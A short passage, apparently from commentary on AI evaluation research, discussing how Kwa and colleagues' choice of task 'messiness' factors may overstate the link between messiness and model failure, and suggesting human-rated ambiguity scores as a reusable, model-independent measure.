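Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they picked messiness factors partly because they expected them to trouble the models of the time. The link between messiness and failure may therefore look stronger than it is, and it may weaken for other models. An ambiguity score from human readers doesn't depend on any model's weaknesses, so researchers can reuse the same bands when they test a newer model.
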